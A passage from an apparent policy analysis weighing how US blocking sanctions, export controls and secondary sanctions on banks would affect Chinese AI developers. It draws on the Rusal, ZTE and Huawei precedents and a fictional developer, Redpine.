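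Four days later, Trump wrote on Twitter that he was working with Xi Jinping to get ZTE back into business, adding "Too many jobs in China lost." The two governments were holding trade talks at the time. On June 7, the Commerce Department announced a new settlement. ZTE had to pay a $1 billion fine and put another $400 million in escrow, on top of the $892 million it had already paid. Akin Gump calls this the largest penalty BIS had ever imposed on a foreign company.

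ZTE also had to replace its board and senior managers and accept a team of compliance monitors, chosen by BIS, for ten years. BIS suspended a new export ban for the same period and could activate it if ZTE broke the deal. It lifted the first ban in July, shortly after ZTE made the escrow deposit (Crowell & Moring, 2018). The Senate passed a defense bill that would have restored the ban, but House and Senate negotiators removed that provision.

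The ban on ZTE lasted three months. The company's revenue fell by 21 percent in 2018, to 85.5 billion yuan, and it lost about 7 billion yuan, much of it because of the fine. It was profitable again in 2019.

The cutoff also hurt ZTE's suppliers and customers. Acacia Communications, an American maker of optical parts, depended on ZTE for about 30 percent of its revenue, and its shares fell by more than a third in one day. The African mobile operator MTN had to draw up contingency plans because its networks used ZTE equipment. But Trump said he stepped in out of concern for jobs in China, and the trade talks were another reason.

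ZTE is the clearest case of an American export ban bringing a large technology company to a halt, but the ban ended too soon to show whether ZTE would have gone bankrupt or whether the Chinese government would have rescued it.

### Huawei

Huawei had more warning than ZTE. It had begun stockpiling components by mid-2018, soon after the ban on ZTE, and had at least three months' supply when BIS put it on the Entity List in May 2019, according to Fortune (2019). It kept buying afterwards, and its inventories grew by 73 percent in 2019, to 167 billion yuan.

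BIS listed Huawei mainly over alleged violations of the sanctions on Iran. The listing did less damage than many people expected, because it generally did not cover foreign-made products with less than 25 percent controlled American content. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC could still manufacture the phone processors Huawei designed. Huawei's first big loss was the ability to put Google's apps on new phones. That hardly mattered in China, where Google's services are blocked, but it badly hurt sales in Europe.

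BIS closed the gap in two steps. In May 2020, it required a license for chips that Huawei had designed if a foreign factory made them with certain American equipment or software. TSMC and every other leading chipmaker used such equipment. In August, BIS extended the rule to chips designed by other companies, so Huawei couldn't buy standard processors instead. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in mid-September, 16 months after the original listing.

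Huawei had just overtaken Samsung for one quarter as the world's largest smartphone maker. In November 2020 it sold Honor, its budget phone brand, so that Honor could buy chips again. Huawei's revenue from phones and other consumer products halved the next year, from 483 billion yuan to 243 billion, partly because of the sale.

The table gives the figures from Huawei's annual reports. The latest come from Huawei (2026).

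| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Net profit (billion yuan) | Main event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 59.3 | Huawei stockpiles parts |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 62.7 | Entity List |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 64.6 | Rules on foreign-made chips |
| 2021 | 636.8 | 113.7 | Phone sales collapse |
| 2022 | 642.3 | 35.6 | |
| 2023 | 704.2 | 87.0 | Return to advanced phone chips |
| 2024 | 862.1 | 62.6 | |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 68.0 | |

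Huawei's record profit in 2021 came largely from selling Honor and other businesses. Its revenue fell by 29 percent that year, but the company was never close to failing. It still sold network equipment, which needs far fewer advanced chips than phones do, and it had a huge home market.

In August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone with a processor made in China by SMIC. Huawei had taken almost three years to replace TSMC, and the replacement was worse. SMIC made the chip with a 7-nanometer process, while Huawei's best phones of 2020 had used 5-nanometer chips from TSMC. A smaller number generally means a faster and more efficient chip.

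Fortune (2025) described Huawei as "thriving" after its revenue grew by 22 percent in 2024. *Huawei Sees Revenue Growth Slow in 2025 as Earnings Remain 'Steady'* (Zhang, 2026) reports that growth then slowed to 2.2 percent in 2025. Revenue that year was still slightly below its 2020 peak. To stay near that peak, Huawei has had to spend much more on research and development. It spent 192 billion yuan in 2025, nearly twice as much as in 2018, while its revenue was only 22 percent higher. Not all of that spending went on replacing American technology, but sanctions can be expensive for a company even when they fail to stop it.

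Huawei also never faced a complete ban like ZTE's. BIS gave American companies licenses to sell it some products, including older Qualcomm phone chips and Intel laptop processors, and revoked some of the licenses only in 2024. Huawei's recovery therefore doesn't show that it would have survived a denial order in 2018.

### Huawei's AI chips

By 2026, Huawei had become China's main alternative to Nvidia. Its Ascend chips can train and run AI models. According to ServerNews' *Глава Huawei* (2026), Eric Xu, one of Huawei's leaders, said in the fall that these chips now outsell Nvidia's in China, but he admitted that reliable figures on Nvidia's share were hard to get. Any such lead would also be due in large part to US export controls on Nvidia's best chips.

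In September, Huawei announced two new chips for 2027, the 960DT in the first quarter and the 960PR in the third (AsiaOne, *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips*, 2026). The version meant for training is due three quarters earlier than planned, but Huawei concedes that it can't make enough chips to meet demand (Peddie, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, 2026). Huawei still trails Nvidia's top products, though it is exploring sales in countries such as Malaysia and Egypt (The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*, 2026).

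Some of Huawei's progress came from factories outside China. In 2024, the research firm TechInsights took apart an Ascend processor and found silicon made by TSMC, four years after TSMC was supposed to stop supplying Huawei. TSMC cut off Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that had ordered matching chips, and BIS put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. Huawei's supply of AI chips would probably have grown more slowly if BIS had caught this earlier.

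### The plan to block Huawei

In 2019, the Trump administration considered going much further by putting Huawei on the SDN List. National Security Council officials discussed the idea, and the administration drafted a memo and held interagency meetings, according to a Reuters report carried by Daily Sabah (2019). Two of the report's sources said officials saw the listing as the "nuclear option". The White House shelved the plan in favor of restricting what Huawei could buy from American companies, Chen wrote in the South China Morning Post.

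Blocking Huawei would have hurt American allies whose 4G networks used its equipment. A European phone company, for example, might have been unable to pay Huawei in dollars for parts and repairs. Treasury could have licensed those payments, but experts told Reuters it was reluctant to grant many exemptions because they would weaken the sanction. Treasury had already had to make large exemptions for Rusal, and Huawei was a much bigger company.

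BIS had to make exceptions even to the Entity List. Days after listing Huawei, it issued a temporary license so that existing networks and phones could keep getting updates. Some of the networks belonged to small phone companies in rural America. BIS kept renewing the license until August 2020.

Ten House Republicans revived the idea of a block after Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro. On September 14, 2023, they wrote to the head of BIS calling for full blocking sanctions on Huawei and SMIC, and for a new sanctions program against Chinese companies that flout American technology controls. In the letter, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), they also asked BIS to revoke every existing license for the two companies and called for criminal charges against their executives. The lawmakers took the phone as a sign that someone had broken the export rules, but it could also have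 meant that the rules had gaps. The administration did not impose blocking sanctions on either company.

### The three cases compared

| | Rusal | ZTE | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Blocking sanctions | Export denial order | Entity List, then rules on foreign-made chips |
| Dependence on US supply | Low; it depended more on dollar payments and Western customers | Very high, especially for phone processors | High for advanced chips, lower for network equipment |
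| Time to harm | Days for its access to exchanges, months for its sales | 24 days until main operations stopped | 16 months until it lost TSMC, then a sharp fall in revenue |
| Harm to bystanders | Higher metal prices; plants in several countries at risk | American suppliers and foreign phone networks | American suppliers, rural networks and foreign phone companies |
| Substitutes found | Few; licenses kept customers buying | None in three months | Chinese phone chips after almost three years, but less advanced |
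| Final result | Owner cut his stake; OFAC lifted the block after almost ten months | Paid, changed managers and accepted monitors; BIS lifted the ban after three months | Still under restrictions, with revenue near its peak |

The speed of the damage seems to have depended on whether the company had a stockpile and whether anyone outside American control could supply what it lacked. ZTE had neither advantage in April 2018, whereas Huawei had a stockpile and, for the first year, TSMC as a supplier. Three companies are too few for a general rule, and politics shaped each outcome.

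Harm to bystanders also limited how much pressure Washington was willing to apply, in Rusal's case within only 17 days. A narrow exemption could not easily prevent that harm, because the same payment that kept an Irish refinery open also supported Rusal. Before officials announce a block they intend to keep on a company with many foreign customers, they need to work out who will be hurt and what those people may still buy.

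### Which of them does an AI developer resemble?

A Chinese frontier AI developer resembles ZTE in wanting American chips that have no equal, but it depends less on steady deliveries. ZTE used up a processor with every phone it made, so its production lines stopped soon after deliveries did. An AI developer can use the same chips for years. If BIS imposed a denial order on a hypothetical developer called Redpine, the chips in its own data center would keep working, and it could go on training models and serving customers in China. It would have trouble expanding and replacing broken equipment, so it would probably fall behind slowly. A sudden stop would be more likely if Redpine rented its chips from a foreign cloud company, which could close its account in a day.

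A cutoff would also no longer be a surprise. Chinese developers have had years since the chip controls of October 2022 to stockpile chips, rent computing power abroad or adapt to Chinese hardware. ZTE had about six weeks between its confession and the ban, and no Chinese company could sell it a comparable phone processor. Redpine can at least try to buy chips from Huawei, though it may not be able to get enough.

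In this respect, Redpine is closer to Huawei, which also had skilled engineers, a large home market and a government that wanted it to survive. The main difference is that Huawei could pay for years of chip research out of its network business, while a young AI company may lose money every year and depend on investors. Sanctions that scare off investors could therefore hurt Redpine more than they hurt Huawei, unless the state provides the money instead, as Chinese cities did for Zhipu.

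A block on an AI developer should harm bystanders less than the block on Rusal did, at least while most of the developer's customers can switch easily. Aluminum buyers were stuck because nobody could quickly replace 6 percent of the world's supply. If OFAC blocked Redpine, the Ohio insurer that uses its software would have to stop paying for it, but the insurer could probably move to another company's model within weeks, since many developers sell similar ones. Pressure on Washington to back down would be more likely to come from Beijing, as it did with ZTE.

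Rusal and ZTE could also get the restrictions lifted, Rusal if Deripaska gave up shares and ZTE if it paid a fine and fired its managers. Washington never gave Huawei such clear terms. In 2019, Huawei's executives believed the company had become a bargaining chip in the trade war and could buy from American suppliers again once Washington and Beijing made a deal. Trump encouraged this belief by saying he might intervene in the criminal case against Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, if that would help him get a trade deal. Huawei, like DeepSeek later, therefore had less reason to change its behavior.

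If Washington sanctioned Redpine over a dangerous model, any settlement would be harder to enforce than those with En+ and ZTE. OFAC can read En+'s share register and board minutes, but the same records from Redpine would reveal little about what it is training. Inspectors would need access to its computers and staff. ZTE accepted American-appointed monitors for ten years, but only after its business had stopped, and their job was to check whether it obeyed export law. Beijing would be much less likely to let Americans inspect one of its leading AI developers, especially one that could keep operating without a deal.

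## What does a frontier AI developer depend on that sanctions can reach?

Export controls already restrict the computing power that Chinese AI developers can get. Blocking sanctions would mostly add pressure on their access to money, customers and American software. The sanctions would also hurt some developers much more than others, because MiniMax earns most of its revenue abroad while DeepSeek developed with funding from a Chinese hedge fund.

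### Chips and power

DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, had about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before the United States restricted them in October 2022. DeepSeek later trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 2,048 of the weaker H800 chips. Sanctions cannot disable chips that a developer already has. BIS said in May 2026 that Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries also need licenses for advanced chips (*BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*, 2026). But legitimate data center operators could keep using and servicing their existing chips until further notice, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026).

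A block would also bar Nvidia from supporting a developer's chips, but the developer would not run short of spares for years. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 Nvidia chips, faults in the chips or their memory interrupted training about 220 times in 54 days. Even if every fault had destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost only about 9 percent of its chips in a year at that rate.

New chips are a bigger problem. Chinese developers can't legally buy Nvidia's best chips, but since January 2026 they have had a chance of getting the older H200. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for chips of that class going to China. Exporters may ship no more than half as many of a chip to China as to customers in the United States, and an American laboratory must test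 the chips first. The rule kept the presumption of refusal for Chinese companies' sites abroad, so Moonshot may have a better chance of getting H200s for a site in Beijing than for one it owns in Kuala Lumpur.

Huawei is the main Chinese substitute, though it can't make enough chips to meet demand. Cambricon and Moore Threads also sell chips, and Alibaba designs its own. Chinese factories still depend on foreign chipmaking equipment and imported high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor.

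Switching chips is also slow because engineers have to adapt their training software. The Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei chips, run into repeated technical problems and gone back to Nvidia for training. DeepSeek kept trying to use Huawei's chips to run the finished model, which is easier. Zhipu, now called Z.ai, has gone further and brought part of its own data center online with Chinese chips, according to Constantin's *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (2026).

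Chinese chips use more electricity than Nvidia's for the same work. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that a 384-chip Huawei system had about 1.7 times the computing power of Nvidia's comparable 72-chip system but drew almost four times as much electricity. China can supply the extra electricity more easily than most countries, since it generates more than twice as much as the United States. Chinese companies supply the power and put up the buildings, so American sanctions hardly affect either.

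### The rule on rented computing power

Until recently, Chinese developers could avoid the limits on buying chips by renting chips in other countries. BIS said in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing computing power over the internet was not an export, because the customer received no chip or software (law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, 2026). A company in Beijing could therefore train a model in Malaysia on Nvidia chips that it could not have imported.

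Rented Nvidia chips abroad were crucial to Moonshot's development of Kimi K3, according to a report by The Information cited in *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), from the German site KIberblick. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the Malaysian state of Johor.

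On November 19, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted such rentals. Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Their role is unusual and suggests that pressure for a tougher line came from outside BIS, which had added almost no Chinese companies to the Entity List for a year.

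#### What triggers a license

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere outside the United States if the sender knows that the center will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau, or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center takes on such customers after receiving its chips, its owner or operator needs the license. The rule does not regulate the rental contract itself.

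BIS set the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

KIberblick puts the limit at about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s. If the invented developer Redpine rents 2,000 H100s in Johor, the data center is far over the limit. Data centers that already had such customers must get a license within 90 days, by February 17, 2027, or "face future export restrictions".

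BIS reviews license applications case by case, so it may approve some. Online shops and social media companies can keep renting chips without a license for the systems that recommend products and posts.

The second part of the rule requires a license to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS thinks the chips are more likely to be diverted. Companies headquartered in the US are exempt if the required reports are filed. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) says that governments that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

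#### The gaps

*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that BIS applies the threshold to a single data center or to several linked to work as one. A developer might therefore rent 700 H100s at each of ten unconnected sites. That would be awkward for training one very large model, because the chips have to exchange data constantly, but would work well for serving customers or running experiments.

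Even with only 750 H100s, a developer would need just about five months to train a model like DeepSeek's V3. DeepSeek reported that the training took 2.79 million hours of chip time, not counting earlier experiments. But V3 came out in December 2024, and the best models of 2026 are much more demanding to train.

Data centers inside the United States are another gap. Carnegie Endowment (2026) noted in May that Chinese companies could legally rent from clouds in the United States as well as in third countries. The new rule covers exports and transfers abroad, so it does not apply to chips that stay in American data centers.

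Enforcement depends on what suppliers know. They have to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but a developer can rent computing power through a Singapore company whose owners are hard to trace. The exemption for recommendation systems may also be difficult to police, since the chips used for those systems can also train a language model at night.

### What the November delays show

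A week after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that two Chinese developers were having difficulties. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November but had not done so. One person familiar with the matter told Reuters that the American computing restrictions could push the release from the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or later, according to the version published by The Business Times.

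Moonshot usually releases a major model about every six months. Losing all its overseas computing power could stretch that interval to a year or more, which would delay its next flagship, Kimi K4, to around mid-2027. According to Constantin, Moonshot is trying harder to rent capacity in Europe and plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. The rule's threshold applies in Europe too, so moving there would not by itself get around it. But European countries are not among the five that need a license for every shipment, so data centers there can more easily get chips for other customers.

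This evidence is useful but not strong. The sources were anonymous, some claims came from one person, and much of what they said was a forecast. The many outlets that covered the story mostly repeated the same Reuters report. Insiders may also prefer to blame Washington for a late model, especially when investors are watching.

GLM-5.5 was already running late when the rule took effect, so the rule can hardly be the main reason Z.ai missed November. One of Reuters' sources attributed part of the delay to American companies' safeguards against distillation. The model is also four times as large as the 750-billion-parameter model behind Z.ai's previous release, GLM-5.4, and large projects often run late without outside interference.

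The safeguards had already slowed Moonshot's work, but the computing rule had yet to affect it. The one-year interval is also based on a total cutoff. The rule allows smaller rentals and licenses, so the delay could be shorter.

Falling rental prices are weak evidence that the rule has reduced Chinese demand. The rent for Nvidia's B300 chip fell by 7 percent in the weeks after the end of October, from $7.72 to $7.19 an hour, and Asian data centers were looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times. But rental prices also depend on the supply of new chips.

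### Access to stronger American models

American companies can use safeguards to slow a Chinese rival without sanctions. OpenAI stopped serving customers in China in July 2024, and Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by Chinese firms in September 2025. Both have also made their models harder to distill, and Moonshot has responded by distilling models from Google and Meta instead, Reuters reported.

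Moonshot seems to have found these substitutes quickly, although nobody has shown that they are as useful. A developer can also train on the outputs of open-weight models, and no American company can cut off access to such a model once someone has downloaded it.

The government can also restrict a model through export controls. According to Schneider (2026), in *Emergency Pod*, Anthropic took its new Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, within days of launch, after BIS sent a private letter restricting foreign access. That measure affected foreigners in general, not Chinese developers specifically.

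Putting Moonshot on the SDN List would mainly change the incentives of American companies. Google would risk a fine even if Moonshot had bought access through a false account. Google, Meta and resellers of American models would have a stronger reason to check who their customers are.

### Money

Chinese developers fund themselves in different ways. Z.ai raised about $560 million and MiniMax about $620 million when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. Alibaba and the Abu Dhabi Investment Authority were among the early backers of MiniMax's offering. Moonshot is private and raised $500 million around the end of 2025 in a round led by IDG Capital, with money from Alibaba and Tencent. High-Flyer's profits paid for DeepSeek's early models. Alibaba can pay for AI out of its shopping and cloud businesses, and in February 2025 it promised to spend at least 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion)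 on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years.

The investment ban would reach only the three listed companies. US rules on outbound investment already keep most US venture capital out of private developers of large models. Z.ai and MiniMax need outside money, since Z.ai lost nearly 3 billion yuan in 2024 on revenue of 312 million, but they could still sell new shares in Hong Kong to Chinese, Middle Eastern and other Asian investors. Alibaba has more American shareholders, but it rarely needs to sell them new shares.

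Blocking a developer would also frighten other investors. Rusal's shares in Hong Kong lost half their value on the first trading day after OFAC blocked the company in 2018, although most traders there could still legally buy them. Brokers and fund managers with American clients would probably stop handling a blocked developer's shares.

The Chinese state is the most likely source of replacement funding. City funds had already supported Z.ai after its Entity List designation, and a national AI fund with 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion) started in 2025. State investors could probably rescue one developer within a few months. Supporting several for years would cost more, particularly if those developers were also losing foreign revenue.

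### Customers and payments

MiniMax has the most to lose because more than 70 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2025 came from outside mainland China, much of it from consumer apps. Blocking sanctions would immediately stop American users from paying and American card networks and banks from handling payments from users elsewhere. Users in Brazil or Germany could still pay in another way, but few would set up a yuan account to use an AI chat app.

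Foreign businesses could keep paying for Moonshot's service more easily than consumers could, because a company that wants the service enough can arrange to pay in yuan or buy through a local reseller. Some would switch to another developer instead. A developer would lose little revenue directly if people who run its open-weight model on their own machines stopped using it.

If MiniMax lost its foreign revenue, the obvious substitute would be selling more in China, but prices there are low because so many companies offer similar models. Replacing the revenue would probably take more than a year.

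Export controls leave all of this alone, and Americans can still buy Z.ai's service.

### Software and app stores

Chinese developers use a lot of American software. Most models that run on Nvidia chips use CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Developers also share code on GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and models on Hugging Face, an American company. Export controls generally exempt code that anyone can download for free, so Z.ai can still use much of this software despite being on the Entity List.

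Blocking sanctions would go further because they cover services. After Treasury fully blocked the Russian bank Sberbank in April 2022, GitHub suspended the account of its AI laboratory, and Apple removed the bank's apps from its store. Sberbank told customers to use its website and later helped launch a Russian alternative to GitHub. It released its GigaChat models in 2023, which shows that a blocked company can keep developing AI. Those models were not among the world's best, so the case is not evidence that such a company can keep up with the leaders.

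A Chinese developer could move its code to Gitee or its models to Alibaba's ModelScope within days. CUDA would be harder to replace, because Chinese chips need different software, but the developer's existing copies would keep working on the Nvidia chips it already has.

Apple would have to remove a blocked developer's app in China too, because the ban on dealings applies to American companies everywhere. Android users in China would be largely unaffected, since they get their apps from Chinese stores. Outside China, the developer would lose both Apple's and Google's stores, and its website would be a poor substitute because people find apps by browsing the stores.

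### Staff

Most of DeepSeek's researchers are Chinese citizens working in China. In a 2025 study, Stanford's Hoover Institution traced the careers of about 200 people credited on DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never studied or worked abroad. Blocking sanctions would force American citizens and permanent residents to leave the company, and other foreigners might worry about their chances of getting a US visa.

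In October 2022, BIS set a precedent in chipmaking by barring Americans without a license from helping Chinese factories make advanced chips. Chinese equipment makers quickly took American staff off such work. Losing a few senior people could hurt a small AI laboratory for months, but China trains enough AI researchers to replace most of them.

### How much would a block add?

The table compares the three kinds of measure. The switching times are rough estimates, because few developers have had to make these changes.

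| Dependency | Main suppliers | Block | Investment ban | Export controls | Substitute and time to switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips already owned | Nvidia | Stops American support | No | Can restrict spare parts | Existing chips run for years |
| New chips | Nvidia | Yes | No | Yes, already in force | Huawei and other Chinese chips; a year or more |
| Rented computing power abroad | Data centers in Southeast Asia and elsewhere | American operators must stop; others may | No | Yes, above the November threshold | Chinese data centers; six months or more |
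| Electricity and buildings | Chinese companies | Hardly | No | Hardly | None needed |
| Capital and listings | Hong Kong investors, Chinese technology groups, the state | Americans must stop; others may | Public securities only | No | State and other Chinese money; months |
| Dollar payments | Banks and card networks | Yes | No | No | Yuan payments; weeks for businesses, much longer for consumers |
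| Stronger US models | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta | Yes | No | Through special orders | Other models; weeks, perhaps with worse results |
| Software and code hosting | Nvidia, GitHub, Hugging Face | Accounts and support | No | Partly; published code is exempt | Chinese hosts in days; CUDA in a year or more |
| App stores | Apple, Google | Yes | No | No | Websites and Chinese Android stores; days, but with lost users |
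| Foreign customers | Consumers and businesses abroad | Americans must stop; others may | No | No | Chinese customers; a year or more |
| Staff | Mostly Chinese citizens | Americans must leave | No | Rarely | Chinese graduates; months |

A block would add fairly little to existing export controls in limiting the training of new models. Its main technical benefit would be to make American cloud companies cut the developer off everywhere, including at data centers in the United States and for rentals below the November threshold. It would also give American AI companies more reason to stop distillation. If BIS enforces the new rule well, most of the remaining pressure on computing power will come from it.

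The commercial damage would be much greater, at least for some companies. MiniMax could lose most of its revenue and many of its investors at once. Moonshot would lose foreign income while having to pay for Chinese chips. Z.ai has already moved part of its computing to Chinese hardware but still needs to raise money in Hong Kong. DeepSeek would probably suffer least, provided it can still rely on Chinese money.

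Alibaba could survive losing its foreign AI customers, but a block would also hit its international shopping sites, its cloud business and the many American funds that own its shares. These effects would make US officials hesitate for much the same reasons as they did over Hikvision and Huawei.

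## Can secondary sanctions bring in foreign banks, and how does China answer?

If OFAC blocked a Chinese AI developer, American companies would have to stop doing business with it at once, but most of its suppliers elsewhere could legally continue. Washington uses secondary sanctions to pressure those suppliers to stop too, usually starting with their banks. Almost every international bank keeps dollar accounts at banks in the United States, called correspondent accounts, to make dollar payments for its customers. If Treasury orders American banks to close a foreign bank's correspondent accounts, that bank loses direct access to the dollar.

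### A payment to a Malaysian data center

Suppose OFAC has blocked Redpine AI, the fictional Hangzhou developer, which pays $1 million a month to rent chips at a data center in Johor, Malaysia. If Redpine pays in dollars, the money has to pass through a New York bank to reach the data center's Malaysian bank, and primary sanctions require the New York bank to freeze the payment.

Redpine can avoid New York by paying in renminbi, also called yuan. Its bank can send the money through CIPS, China's cross-border payment system, without any American handling it. Only the threat of secondary sanctions can then stop the payment, and the Malaysian bank has the most to fear from those sanctions.

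Suppose the Malaysian bank charges 0.1 percent, or $12,000 a year, and $100 million of its annual profit depends on its dollar business. It loses money on Redpine if it thinks the yearly chance of being cut off is higher than:

$12,000 ÷ $100,000,000 = 0.012%

That is about 1 in 8,300, so Treasury can deter a bank like this without punishing many others. The threat has little effect on a small bank with no dollar business.

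If a Chinese group owns the data center, Redpine could also pay the group's head office in China, so no money would have to cross a border. The data center would still be at risk, since Treasury can block companies that help a blocked company and Washington controls the supply of the data center's chips.

Treasury's power over the Malaysian bank also depends on the program it used against Redpine. Its Iran and Russia programs let it close a bank's US accounts without freezing everything else the bank owns. The cyber order doesn't include that option, so Treasury would have to block the bank completely, which is hard to imagine if the bank is large. PAIPA covers those who supported the theft of a trade secret, and a bank that only handles a customer's payments probably hasn't done that. A new order on dangerous AI would need its own clause on foreign banks.

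### Bank of Kunlun

On July 31, 2012, Treasury took its best-known action against a Chinese bank, Bank of Kunlun, which had kept serving Iranian banks that Washington had blocked over weapons programs and terrorism. Treasury gave American banks ten days to close any accounts they held for Kunlun, according to OFAC's *Release of Iran Executive Order* (2012).

OFAC said at the time that Treasury had contacted more than 120 financial institutions and bank regulators about the law since 2010. Treasury sanctioned only Kunlun and Iraq's Elaf Islamic Bank. It lifted the sanctions on Elaf within a year, after the bank cut its Iranian ties.

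Kunlun kept its Iranian business and became the main channel for payments between China and Iran. The state-owned China National Petroleum Corporation was a major shareholder, according to Cleary Gottlieb. China could use Kunlun for these payments because the bank had already lost its dollar accounts. Kunlun was still on OFAC's list in May 2026, nearly 14 years later, according to AI Analytics' *BANK OF KUNLUN CO LTD CAP*.

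Kunlun wasn't entirely immune to US pressure, because its owner, an oil company, still had international interests to protect. When the first Trump administration restored sanctions on Iran in 2018, Reuters reported that the bank would stop taking Iranian payments. Kunlun later resumed only part of that business.

### Chinese banks and Russia

On December 22, 2023, Biden signed an order that threatened foreign banks with sanctions for significant transactions involving Russia's military industry. A bank could lose its US accounts even if it didn't know a transaction involved that industry, according to Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024).

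Chinese banks reacted within weeks. By spring, many, including the giant ICBC, had reportedly stopped accepting even yuan from Russian companies, according to the Bank of Finland's research institute, BOFIT (2024). An anonymous source in Russian business told the newspaper Izvestia that about 80 percent of payments to China were being returned in late March (The Moscow Times, 2024). In June, Bank of China's Russian unit suspended dealings with Russian banks under US sanctions (The Moscow Times' *Bank of China Halts Payments With Sanctioned Russian Lenders* (2024)).

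The Moscow Times, Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński's *Russia's weak spot*, and bne IntelliNews' *Russo-China trade turnover rises 1.9% to $244.81bn in 2024* give trade figures that show how long this lasted.

| Period in 2024 | Chinese exports to Russia compared with a year earlier |
|---|---|
| March | Down almost 16% |
| March and April | Down by double digits |
| August | Up 10% |
| January to August | Almost unchanged |
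| Whole year | Up 4.1% |

The fall in total exports lasted only a few months. Small banks near the Russian border took over some of the payments, and Russian importers opened accounts in third countries or used intermediaries. Some paid with cryptocurrency, cash or gold. Large companies coped better than small ones because they could afford lawyers and accountants.

Total exports understate the sanctions' effect, because Chinese sales of sensitive goods such as heavy trucks, excavators and lathes fell. The workarounds also made imports slower and more expensive. Even so, total exports grew 4.1 percent, a poor result for a policy meant to cut off Russia's supplies, and a cooling Russian economy caused some of the slowdown from earlier years.

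Banks outside China became cautious too. Wiśniewska and Kalwasiński report that in August 2024 banks in the United Arab Emirates were refusing yuan payments for Chinese electronics if the final customer was Russian. A Malaysian bank might well refuse Redpine's payments too.

Ribakova (2025), in *Export Controls and Technology Transfer*, told a congressional commission that Chinese banks were wary of Russian business because their interests elsewhere far outweighed the relatively small Russian market. A Chinese bank can drop a Russian importer with little consequence at home, but it could get into trouble with its own government if it dropped one of China's leading AI developers.

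### Banks caught between two governments

In 2026, Chinese banks faced this problem over five Chinese oil refiners. Treasury had blocked four for processing Iranian crude and added the much larger Hengli Petrochemical (Dalian) on April 24, according to Trivium China (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government had sent letters to two Chinese banks he did not name, warning of secondary sanctions over Iran-related business (AskFuzz, citing Bloomberg).

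On May 2, China's commerce ministry told everyone in China to ignore the sanctions on the five refiners. But China's financial regulator had already advised the largest banks to temporarily stop making new loans to them, according to Bloomberg Law's *China Asks Banks to Pause New Loans to US-Sanctioned Refiner* (2026). The regulator gave the advice verbally before May 1 and told banks not to call in existing loans, according to Reuters, which could not verify the report.

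If the report is right, Beijing had privately advised caution before it publicly ordered defiance. The regulator may have wanted only a pause while the government decided what to do, and nobody has shown that its advice still applied after the ministry's order. Still, this is the closest precedent for a blocked Chinese AI developer, and it suggests that Beijing would try to protect its biggest banks from American penalties even if that did the developer some harm.

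The developer would have other ways to get money. Fortune (2026) points out that the biggest refiners have close ties to state lenders and that banks can use yuan to make transactions less visible to Washington. A state fund with no US accounts could also lend to Redpine directly.

### Malaysia and other hosts

Malaysia matters most here because Johor has become one of Asia's main data center hubs, and Chinese developers rent chips there. Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia also host data centers, while the United Arab Emirates offers computing power and investment.

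Malaysia's official position is that it recognizes only United Nations sanctions, as its home minister told a visiting US Treasury official in May 2024, when the United States was seeking help against Iranian oil sales. Even if the government held to that position, it could fail to keep Redpine's bank account open, because private banks make their own decisions. Hong Kong takes the same position, yet after Treasury sanctioned its leader, Carrie Lam, in 2020, she said the government was paying her in cash because she had no bank account.

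Malaysia has been more cooperative on chips. Since July 2025, anyone who exports high-performance American AI chips from Malaysia, or ships them through it, has had to notify the government and get a permit. In a trade agreement that October, Malaysia also promised to align with US export controls and, as far as its laws allow, to help restrict its citizens' dealings with companies on the Entity List and OFAC's lists.

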